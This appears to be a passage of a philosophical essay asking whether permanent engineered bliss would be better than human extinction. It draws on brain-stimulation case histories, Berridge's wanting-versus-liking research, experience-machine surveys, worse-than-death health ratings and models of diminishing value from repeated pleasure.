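People can describe what stimulation feels like. In 1950 physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans, led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, began putting electrodes in patients' brains. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, puts the total at about 100 patients over three decades. The most famous, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, had a button that stimulated his septal area. According to Heath's figures, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, B-19 pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested whenever anyone took the device away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior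 in a homosexual male*, also mention euphoria and confidence.

As that title indicates, Heath was trying to make a gay man heterosexual. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and Heath paid a prostitute to have sex with him while his electrodes were connected. The New York Review of Books reports Baumeister's finding that two patients in an early Heath study died of brain abscesses after the operation. According to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains*, Heath also tested a drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades.

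This history makes the results less trustworthy. A man in custody had good reason to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data.

A later case is more reliable because nobody was trying to produce pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) quotes the report at length. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, though brief increases in the current did not bring her to orgasm. At her worst she used the device all day, neglecting her family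 and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current, even though high settings disturbed her heart rhythm. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. In the last two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and did almost nothing besides use the device.

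Portenoy and his colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to brain stimulation. It is much less clear that their patient was happy, because she begged her family to take the stimulator away, which someone in bliss would be unlikely to do.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has an explanation for cases like hers. His paper *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it. Until the late 1980s, he and his colleagues thought the two always went together. Most neuroscientists also believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure.

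To measure liking separately, Berridge's team watched rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes, and they gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. When the team destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats lost all desire to eat but still showed normal signs of liking sugar. When the team instead stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, the rats ate eagerly but showed no more liking for the food than before.

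Later studies of people supported the same conclusion. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a food or drug, but not how much they say they like it. A medicine that raises dopamine does not make healthy volunteers report more pleasure. Under some conditions, cocaine users will work for doses too weak for them to feel. Berridge also describes patients with Parkinson's disease who took newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Fifteen per cent or more developed compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, without seeming to enjoy these activities more than before.

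If the electrodes in the early experiments mainly activated this system, the rats may have pressed the lever thousands of times without much pleasure. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) suggests that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may not have produced pleasure. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge thinks that B-19 wanted to turn the electrodes on but did not enjoy the stimulation.

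This goes further than the evidence. B-19 reportedly said that he felt pleasure. HedWeb's *Physical Control of the Mind*, an extract from a book by the brain-implant pioneer José Delgado, describes 23 patients with schizophrenia who became more alert under septal stimulation, sometimes with euphoria or pleasure. Gizmodo points out that people readily say they are enjoying themselves, but also reports that a woman who compulsively used her electrodes said they felt good and also made her feel guilty and anxious. Her case suggests that she felt both pleasure and distress, rather than craving alone.

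Some neuroscientists also doubt that the two systems are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory that genes specify certain things as rewards, and that this one specification explains both why animals work for them and why they feel good on getting them. That would be a simple arrangement for evolution to produce. The theory fits ordinary rewards well, but an electrode could still activate one part of the arrangement without the other.

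Wanting is also directed at something in particular. Berridge mentions a man in Cologne who, when doctors first switched on his electrode, remarked that he had never visited the cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. In rats with constantly high dopamine, the desire for a reward surged when a reminder of it appeared and faded within about a minute of the reminder's removal. So people in a bare room under constant stimulation of this system might feel very little, with neither bliss nor continual craving, unless they imagined reminders themselves.

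### Where liking comes from

Engineers who wanted to produce pleasure would need different targets. Berridge's group has found several "hedonic hotspots", small areas where the right drug can double or triple a rat's signs of liking for sugar. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and by extrapolation perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. They respond to the brain's own opioids and some other chemicals, but not to dopamine. If experimenters stimulate one hotspot while suppressing another, liking does not increase. Berridge thinks the fragility of this system may help explain why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

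Some evidence from humans suggests that opioids contribute to pleasure. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of money. It also reduced activity in reward areas of the brain when the pictures appeared, but not while the volunteers waited for them.

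Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot near the base of the rat's forebrain. Injecting any of three drugs there increased the rats' liking for sugar. In a neighbouring part of the tubercle, none of the drugs increased liking, and one slightly reduced it. The rats showed no signs of liking before the sugar reached their mouths, so the drugs seemed to amplify an existing pleasure rather than create one.

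If human brains work the same way, engineered bliss may require something for the drug to amplify, such as a taste, a warm bath or a piece of music, rather than raw stimulation alone. This would be closer to the pleasure "gloss" that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined spreading over everything people sense. But a test that relies on reactions to taste could easily miss a pleasure unrelated to taste.

*Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts a "bolt-on view", on which one circuit or set of circuits makes every pleasant experience pleasant, with the view that the pleasures of music and drinking differ in their underlying physiology. It finds that the research so far favours a common basis. If that is right, engineers could make almost anything delightful by controlling a single system.

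### A patient who asked to be happier

The best evidence that an electrode can make someone feel happy comes from a routine appointment in Germany. A 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. After he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports that at 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8, and at 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts he rated his happiness 10, reported no anxiety and smiled broadly. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

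They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn it up, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. In a 2012 paper on the case, Synofzik and two colleagues wrote that doctors need not exceed therapeutic levels at a patient's request, just as patients do not choose their pacemaker settings. They did not think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily wrong, but they objected that nobody had shown it would benefit the patient and that the treatment was expensive.

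The man described a feeling as it happened, rather than just pressing a button, so craving alone does not explain his report well. But his ratings cover one short session, and a man who normally rated his happiness at 2 might give a 10 to something well short of ecstasy. The result at 5 volts also suggests that stronger stimulation does not always bring more pleasure. Because Synofzik refused, nobody found out whether 4 volts would still have felt wonderful a month later. The man soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

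Doctors who use brain stimulation to treat depression have followed patients for longer, but most of them are not trying to produce bliss. The neurologist Helen Mayberg targets an area that is overactive in depressed people. In 2003 her first patient felt a sudden calm that was like seeing the first shoots of spring and that disappeared when the current stopped. Over the following months, many patients improved gradually and without euphoria. Mayberg describes this as bringing them from minus 10 to 0. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the reward system, told Nautilus that too much current made his patients tingle, as if they had drunk too much coffee, but never made them manic. A tranquilist like Gloor would consider Mayberg's zero already perfect, but these patients provide little evidence that stimulation could achieve the state far above zero that a hedonist might hope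 for.

### Whether the pleasure would last

People's moods usually return to a personal set-point after good or bad events. Gómez-Emilsson describes a mathematical model of this process, in which mood varies at random but something always pulls it back. In a simplified version, if an event lifts someone's mood by *b* points above a set-point *m*, and half of the remaining lift disappears every *h* days, their expected mood after *t* days is

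*m* + *b* × (½)^(*t*/*h*)

With a lift of 8 points and a half-life of 2 days, only 1 point is left after 6 days. Engineers who wanted lasting bliss would have to keep lifting the mood or raise *m*. Some people are born with a high set-point and enjoy life most of the time, so *m* can be well above average in a working human brain, though we can't tell from these people whether it could be anywhere near ecstasy.

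Drugs are a poor way to keep lifting it. Gómez-Emilsson explains that each dose tends to have less effect than the last, and that stopping brings on the opposite feeling. He claims that electrodes avoid both problems and that the bliss they produce does not seem to fade. Olds's experiments partly support this. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept stimulating themselves until they were exhausted, but rats with electrodes further forward slowed down sharply after four to eight hours.

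But these results, too, measure wanting. Berridge argues that in addiction the brain's wanting system can become more sensitive and stay that way for years, even as people enjoy the drug less. A rat that keeps pressing the lever might therefore be enjoying it less and less. Mayberg expects that patients with electrodes in the reward system would eventually demand more and more current.

Buddhist tradition describes a series of deeply absorbed meditative states, the jhanas, which experienced meditators say they can enter at will. The first brings rapture. In the later ones the rapture gives way to quiet contentment, and finally to a calm without pleasure or pain, which the tradition ranks higher. If these descriptions are accurate, an unaltered brain can produce strong pleasure without drugs or electrodes. The pleasure does not last, however, because meditators either come out of these states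 or progress to the ones without pleasure.

Gómez-Emilsson found a more modest effect when he analysed the moods that hundreds of thousands of people recorded on a social network. Those who chose words such as "blessed" or "blissful" stayed in a good mood longer than he expected, and people who gave religious or spiritual reasons for their mood also tended to stay happy longer. This is evidence that some good moods resist adaptation, but these people were probably feeling far less than total pleasure.

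### Reward that never varies

Even if engineers could prevent adaptation, they would still face Pearce's objection that uniform reward is incompatible with intelligence. A simple model of learning shows why. Let *V* be how much reward an animal expects from an action, and *r* the reward it gets. After each attempt it corrects its expectation by a fraction *a* of the error:

new *V* = *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

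Suppose every action brings a reward of 100, the animal begins by expecting no reward, and *a* is 0.1. The error shrinks by a tenth with each attempt and is less than 1 after 44 attempts. The animal has then learned that everything is worth about 100, so it has no reason to choose food over poison. Gradients of bliss would avoid this problem, because adding 100 to unequal rewards leaves the differences between them unchanged.

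The argument is strong if the pleasure people feel is also the signal they learn from. Berridge's work gives some reason to doubt that this is always so, because he treats liking, wanting and learning as separate parts of reward. An engineer might be able to hold liking at its maximum while wanting and learning still varied. People would still be drawn to food and away from poison, though both would feel equally wonderful. Nobody has built such a brain, and it might be unstable, because people who always felt equally good might stop caring what happened.

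Pearce's argument also does not show that uniform bliss is impossible. If machines did all the work, people could feel perfect pleasure without being able to learn anything.

### What present brains can show about redesigned ones

All of this evidence comes from brains that evolved to keep animals alive. An animal that stayed perfectly content after one meal would not look for another, which is probably why pleasure fades and wanting outlasts it. These limits come from natural selection rather than the laws of physics, so engineers might enlarge the hotspots, stop receptors from adapting or raise the set-point genetically. The experiments suggest where to start, but they don't show that these changes would work together or that the altered brain could feel bliss for decades. They are even less informative about hedonium, which need not contain anything like a hotspot.

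A hedonist therefore has to allow for failure. Let *p* be the probability that the engineering produces real bliss worth *b*, and suppose that it otherwise produces craving worth −*c*. With extinction at 0, the attempt is better than extinction if

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If bliss is worth 100, craving −25 and extinction 0, the attempt is better than extinction when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If craving is as bad as bliss is good, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

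That chance depends partly on how the engineers, or an AI, would check their work. If they measured happiness by how hard people fought to keep their electrodes, they would have counted Portenoy's patient as a success.

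## What surveys show about refusing the machine and preferring death

Many people say they would turn down lasting pleasure even if engineers could produce it. Philosophers have tested this mostly with Nozick's experience machine, and they usually take the refusals as evidence that people care about something besides pleasure. In these experiments, the alternative to the machine was nearly always ordinary life and hardly ever death, so most of the refusals don't show that people would prefer no future to one of engineered bliss.

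### How many people refuse

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. A few did so because coming out of the tank every two years would be depressing, a reason Nozick can hardly have intended. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 71 per cent of their participants refused the machine.

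Philosophers refuse to enter the machine about as often as students do. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77 per cent of the 1,642 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards "no", 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards "yes", and the rest gave another answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. In PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wonder whether they should have asked if entering would be rational. Someone could think the machine offers the best life available and still be too frightened to enter.

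Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers much more than pleasure. Inglis asked people about a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure and nothing else, and most rejected it. This scenario is the closest to a bliss future of any experiment on the subject.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Someone who takes the pill feels wonderful, perhaps even when the circumstances are sad, but still sees and touches the real world and knows what is happening. This is closer to Bostrom's joyful walk in the woods than to Nozick's tank. The result suggests that many people who refuse the machine object more to losing touch with the world than to engineered pleasure, although people may also find pills less alarming than tanks.

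### Whether the refusals come from bias

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their brains had been in an experience machine all along because of a mistake, and to say whether they would want to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent wanted to return to reality when he told them nothing about their real lives. The figure was 13 per cent when he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. When he told another group that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

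De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) gives everyday examples. Researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per cent chose to swap. In a study of electricity customers, about 60 per cent preferred whichever mix of price and reliability they already had, and only 6 per cent wanted the mix that the other customers had. People tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, and anyone who enters Nozick's machine loses everything familiar. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) repeats the argument and adds that people may also be avoiding a risk.

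De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The Monaco result therefore can't show whether most people would stay. If people prefer what they know, his experiment is also biased towards staying, because he told the students that they already live in the machine.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described a stranger called Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Boris must now choose the machine or reality for good, and nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. Of 77 students, 55 per cent said that Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16 per cent who chose it for themselves in Nozick's story.

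Status quo bias explains only part of that gap, which Weijers (2018) breaks down in *Experience Machine Experiments*. Rewriting the story to remove distractions raised acceptance of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself raised it by another 12, and adding that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine raised it by 12 more. Even after these changes, 45 per cent of the students recommended a life they knew would be much less enjoyable.

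Some people also refuse because they distrust the device. Nozick told readers to ignore practical problems, but about a third of the students who refused his machine in Weijers's experiment gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Another 10 per cent exaggerated parts of the story or called the machine scary or unnatural. Some of these answers were reasonable, since Nozick himself objected that the machine's world was artificial. Without any of them, about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so nearly three-quarters of the remaining students still refused. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), by Guido Löhr, reports experiments in which philosophers were no better at following the rules: 46 per cent of those who preferred reality showed a failure of imagination of this sort, compared with 39 per cent of other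 people.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gives the most direct reply to the charge of bias. Rowland rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives were equally long and equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Critics point out that Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference which life Boris had.

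Even so, a preference for reality when everything else is equal may be very weak. Someone almost certain that only pleasure matters still has good reason to choose the real life if they lose no pleasure by it, in case reality matters too. Rowland suggests that many people value both but give pleasure more weight, which would explain why they chose reality for Boris when he gave up nothing for it and were divided when he gave up a great deal. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) similarly treats people's answers as trade-offs between goods.

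People who refuse the machine may do so more to keep the people they love than to stay in contact with reality. Basil Smith argued against De Brigard that wanting to keep one's own family and home is reasonable rather than biased. Weijers tested this by asking 140 American adults about a machine that gives its user enhanced versions of the people they love but no contact with the real ones, and 42 per cent thought it would be best for them to accept. When he told a different group of 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent accepted. A bliss future would usually include everyone, so people who would refuse the machine to avoid leaving family behind might accept that future.

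### Ordinary life is the wrong comparison

Refusing the machine shows only that someone prefers the rest of their ordinary life, which for anyone with a good life is far better than death. They could still think the machine is nearly as good as that life, almost worthless, or worse than dying. All the refusals in Weijers's, Inglis's and the PhilPapers results are consistent with any of these views. A related complaint on the blog Hands and Cities is that writers on the machine often leave the alternative vague, even though the duties and relationships a person would give up matter a lot to the choice.

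De Brigard's prison story is more helpful because the alternative to the machine is bad: 21 of 24 students preferred the machine to a maximum-security prison. Most people would presumably choose prison over death, and anyone with consistent preferences who ranks the machine above prison and prison above death must also rank the machine above death. But in the story the students would keep their familiar lives, including their friends and plans. The result therefore suggests only that unreality by itself is not worse than death, and it is little evidence about how people would rank constant pleasure with nothing else in it.

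In an informal survey, Scott Alexander asked 1,090 people, mostly his own followers on social media, whether they would rather die painlessly at once or spend the rest of their lives as a McDonald's cashier, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports that they were split, with strong feelings on both sides. Happier people were slightly more willing to accept a bad life to avoid death.

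One of his questions comes close to comparing bliss with nonexistence. He asked how certain of going to Heaven people would have to be to prefer a world with both Heaven and Hell to one in which death is the end.

If Heaven were worth no more than oblivion, it would not be worth any risk of Hell. The 320 people who demanded certainty may have thought that, or they may have thought Hell too terrible to risk. But many others would have accepted some risk, so they must have thought Heaven better than oblivion. Another 69 would have accepted certain damnation. Most people, however, picture Heaven as offering more than pleasure, such as the company of those they have lost.

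Alexander also asked about the ethics of creating new people, and respondents' answers had almost no correlation with what they would choose for themselves. Someone who would choose any life over oblivion might still see no value in creating a planet full of happy people. So researchers can't infer what people think about humanity's future from what they want for themselves.

### Conditions that people rate as worse than death

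Doctors and health economists regularly ask people to compare a way of living with death. Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern questioned 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The patients were at least 60 years old and had advanced cancer or severe heart or lung disease, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. They rated various conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death", according to Rubin's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*, published by CHIBE. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 69 per cent rated incontinence of bowel and bladder as the same as death or worse, as did 67 per cent for needing a breathing tube to live and 54 per cent for needing care round the clock. More than 70 per cent thought life in a wheelchair would be somewhat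 or much better than death.

A person wired for permanent bliss would probably need a feeding tube, constant care and someone to keep them clean. But the surveyed patients had no reason to imagine enjoying life in these conditions, and most had perhaps never experienced them. Their forecasts may be poor, as may those of healthy people who sign advance directives about dementia.

Health economists score such comparisons on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. In one common method, people say how many years *x* of full health would be as good as ten years in some condition, and the condition scores *x*/10. If they would rather die at once than live in it, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten in the condition, and the score becomes (*x* − 10)/10. Someone who thinks ten healthy years followed by ten in the condition are as good as six healthy years gives the condition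 a score of −0.4.

The most widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, describes health by five levels of difficulty with walking, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, giving 3,125 combinations. In *Does context matter?*, a 2025 study, people chose between such states and death. Their answers put 15.5 per cent of the states below death in Australia, 12.2 per cent in the United Kingdom and 5.3 per cent in Ireland. When participants imagined having three months to live and little support, the figures rose to 32.5, 24.6 and 14.7 per cent, so how bad a condition seems depends heavily on what else people imagine along with it.

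These scores can give a rough idea of how people might rate a helpless person who feels no distress. In the scores that Nancy Devlin and colleagues published for England in 2018, the worst possible state, with every problem at its most severe, is worth −0.285. Now keep the person unable to walk, wash or do anything they usually do, but remove all pain and anxiety. The score is

1 − 0.274 − 0.203 − 0.184 = 0.339

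which is well above death. Most of what pushes the worst state below zero is distress, and a bliss future would have none. But the questionnaire has no question about pleasure, which might raise the score, and none about whether the person can still think or recognise anyone, which might lower it.

Evidence about patients with severe brain damage points the other way. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* cites several studies in which people, including doctors, rated a permanent vegetative state as worse than death. A patient with no experiences feels no more pleasure or pain than a corpse, so these people must have had something else in mind, such as dignity or the family's distress. They might also judge permanent bliss by something other than how it feels. But people rated a minimally conscious state, in which patients have brief moments of awareness, as worse than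 a vegetative one. They may have feared that the patient would be aware enough to suffer, which is a reasonable fear but doesn't apply to permanent bliss.

The same article warns that people who call a state worse than death do not always mean that the patient would be better off dead. Interviews with 28 people in Ghana support this warning. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, asked them why they would choose death over certain conditions. Their reasons included avoiding the financial burden on themselves and their families. A future in which machines cared for everyone would remove this financial reason.

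### The machine in place of euthanasia

In an essay for the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, Nicholas McGinnis imagines a terminally ill patient in great pain who wants to end her life. Her doctors offer her the alternative of entering an experience machine and never leaving. Either way, she will have no further contact with the real world or anyone in it. The only difference is that she will go on having experiences in the machine. McGinnis thinks it could be rational for her to choose the machine, because some experience is better than none, even if it is unreal.

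The example removes most of the usual reasons for refusing. The patient would lose her family and projects whether she entered the machine or died, and her status quo is unbearable. The remaining question is whether being deceived for the rest of her life is bad enough to outweigh enjoying it. Many people would probably say it is not, although some would rather die knowing the truth. McGinnis offers no survey showing how many.

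Real patients might also want something the machine can't give them. Official reports from Oregon, where doctors may prescribe lethal drugs to dying patients, list loss of autonomy among patients' concerns far more often than poor pain control. An experience machine could at least make such a patient feel in charge of her life. Electrodes that gave her only pleasure would not create that feeling, though she might stop minding her loss of autonomy.

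McGinnis extends the argument to everyone. He suggests that if growing consumption threatened to destroy humanity, people could move into machines that gave them every luxury for very little energy. At 15 square feet each, seven billion machines would fit into an area smaller than Connecticut. He argues that a preference for reality should not lead us to extinction. But his argument is about what people ought to prefer, and the simulated lives he describes are rich ones that might one day end with a return to the real world.

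Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, imagines the last human alive, who can stay among real, familiar places or enter a machine that simulates the people they knew. They will be equally happy either way. Weijers expects most people to choose the machine. He has not tested this, but if he is right, much of the value people place on the real world depends on other people being in it.

### How bad people think extinction is

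*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about humanity's future as a whole, using an example adapted from Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only about 23 per cent chose the difference between the second and third, which means that few people thought extinction uniquely bad. They seem to have been thinking about the number of deaths, most of which would already occur in the 80 per cent catastrophe.

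The answers changed when the researchers told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, in which people were much happier than they are now. About 77 per cent then thought that extinction was uniquely bad. So most people do count the loss of a future against extinction if that future is good enough, and they probably don't accept Narveson's view that only the harm to existing people matters.

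This result doesn't show whether respondents would also count the loss of a bliss future. The description of utopia consists largely of happiness and the absence of misery, which a bliss future would also have, but respondents probably also imagined families, music and work worth doing. A survey could test this by replacing the utopia with permanent engineered pleasure. If people thought such pleasure almost worthless, the share who called extinction uniquely bad should fall back towards 23 per cent.

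### The question nobody asked

None of these researchers asked people whether a future of permanent bliss would be better or worse than extinction. A survey that did so would have to keep people from judging how the outcome came about. Participants could read that everyone on Earth will fall asleep tonight, through nobody's fault. In one outcome, they all die painlessly and no other sentient beings ever replace them. In the other, they wake to intense pleasure that never fades, machines keep them healthy, and later generations live the same way. Participants would say which outcome is better, with "equally good" and "impossible to compare" among the answers. They would then say how likely an excellent ordinary future would have to be for them to give up the bliss and risk extinction.

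A survey should give different groups different versions of the question. Some participants would judge only what is best for themselves, and others what is best for the world. The bliss could be raw pleasure, a simulated life or the raised moods that Pearce proposes, and people could keep their memories or lose them. One version should include only people who are alive now, and another only people whom machines create after everyone else has died. To test for status quo bias, half of the participants could read that humanity has already lived in bliss for a thousand years and will die tonight unless someone prevents it.

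The researchers should also ask what participants were picturing, since anyone who imagined boredom or a failing machine was judging a different scenario. They would need about 390 people in each group, far more than De Brigard had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent. It would be worth including some patients who have asked for help to die, because they have already had to compare death with the life they are living.

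## Whether more of the same pleasure adds more value

A survey about permanent bliss could also vary how long the bliss lasts. Hedonists who accept the total view think the length matters enormously, because each extra year adds as much value as the one before and a future can contain billions of years. They therefore conclude that bliss is far better than nothing. If repeated pleasure adds less and less value, they may be able to claim only that bliss is better than nothing, not that it is far better.

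### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher Roger Crisp tests this reasoning with a 1997 story, reproduced in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*. An angel offers a soul waiting to be born either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be popular and successful, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks to be Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

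If a life's value is the sum of its pleasures, the soul should choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. Suppose one year as Haydn is worth 10,000 years as the oyster. Haydn's 77 years are then worth the same as 770,000 years as the oyster, and any longer oyster life is better. In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) explains that the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted a conclusion of this kind. McTaggart thought that an oyster-like life, if long enough, could be better than a million years of the richest human life, and eventually a million times better.

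Most people would probably still choose Haydn, but they may be reacting to how faint the oyster's pleasure is rather than to the repetition. Parfit's comparison in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* has the same ambiguity. He imagines choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred more years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity whose only good things are "muzak and potatoes". He prefers the century and denies that any number of drab days could be as good. A hedonist can agree with him about muzak and still think an eternity of ecstasy would be better than a century of it. However, the best things in life on Parfit's list are things like creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships, so someone who shares his view could put engineered pleasure in the same class as the potatoes.

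Kraut defends a similar ranking. He thinks that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, just as a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers. Unlike Nozick, Kraut believes that only experience makes a life go well, but he thinks pleasure is a small part of good experience. If you were looking forward to hearing a new orchestra and someone gave you the pleasure without the sound, you would be deeply disappointed. Kraut says his ranking needs no further explanation, because people know from experience which goods are better. This is reasonable for the oyster, since everyone has felt mild pleasure, but less convincing for engineered bliss, which might be far more intense than anything people have felt.

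Parfit points out that Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is only a little worse than Mozart, other music is only a little worse than Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If a large enough gain in quantity can make up for each small loss of quality, it can make up for all of them together. Engineers could similarly take someone from an ordinary life to pure bliss by removing one interest at a time and offering a much longer and more pleasant life in return. Anyone who rejects the end result has to refuse at least one step, even though that step would take very little from them. Parfit admits that his own view sometimes seems crazy to him. Even if he is right that bliss is worse than a future with Mozart in it, bliss could still be better than extinction.

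### Pleasures that only repeat

Bramble (2016), a hedonist, argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's life if it feels exactly like pleasures they have already had. He discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman's character Porky, who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying obscene sexual activities. Porky is never in pain, lonely or bored, yet his life does not seem to go especially well, however long it lasts. Bramble thinks this is because Porky soon runs out of new pleasures. People who love, learn and enjoy art keep finding new ones, because every friend and great novel is different.

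Heathwood objected that Porky could move to other farms, try other animals and take drugs. Bramble replied that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasures. Engineers might be able to create more varied pleasures. A billion years contains about 8.8 trillion hours, and if pleasure had 43 features that engineers could switch on or off independently, the 2⁴³ combinations would be enough to make every hour different. Bramble would count only differences in how the pleasure feels, and some of these might be slight. Still, his argument is much stronger against unvarying stimulation than against engineered pleasure in general.

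Bramble's view also seems to imply that a familiar morning coffee is worthless. He answers that such pleasures often contain something new, because the café or the conversation has changed. Others are useful because they relax or refresh people, which helps them reach new pleasures. But suppose a woman drinks her usual coffee, enjoys it exactly as much as always, and dies painlessly a minute later. The pleasure was not new and led to nothing, yet it is natural to think she was lucky to have it.

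*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that pain poses a dilemma for Bramble. He could say that repeated pains count even though repeated pleasures don't, but this asymmetry is implausible. If he says that neither counts, he faces a different problem. Suppose two people have each had every pleasure and pain they are capable of by the age of 40. If one then relives the pleasures for ever and the other relives the pains, his view implies that their lives are equally good, which is very hard to believe.

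### When each hour is worth less than the last

A more moderate view is that repeated pleasures add something, but less each time. Suppose that each identical hour is worth 0.9 of the one before. If the first hour is worth *a*, endless hours are worth

*a* + 0.9*a* + 0.81*a* + … = *a*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*a*

To compare this with an ordinary life, let a varied waking hour be worth 1. Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has a life worth about 467,000. Now let the first hour of bliss be worth 10,000. This is generous, but Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky's remark that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt with his epilepsy. (They doubt that he would really have done it.)

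If every hour of bliss counts equally, one person's billion years of it would be worth about 88 quadrillion units. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if each had enjoyed 80 good years, their lives would have been worth a total of about 47 quadrillion. A single wireheaded person's bliss would therefore be worth more than all those lives combined. But if each hour is worth only 90 per cent as much as the one before, the same billion years are worth only 100,000 units, or about 17 years of ordinary life, and 99 per cent of that value comes in the first 44 hours.

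Other rates of decline give very different results:

| How the value of bliss changes | Value of a billion years | Equivalent in ordinary lives |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour is worth the same | 88 quadrillion | 190 billion |
| Each year is worth 0.9 of the year before | 877 million | 1,900 |
| The *n*th hour is worth 1/*n* of the first | 304,000 | 0.65 |
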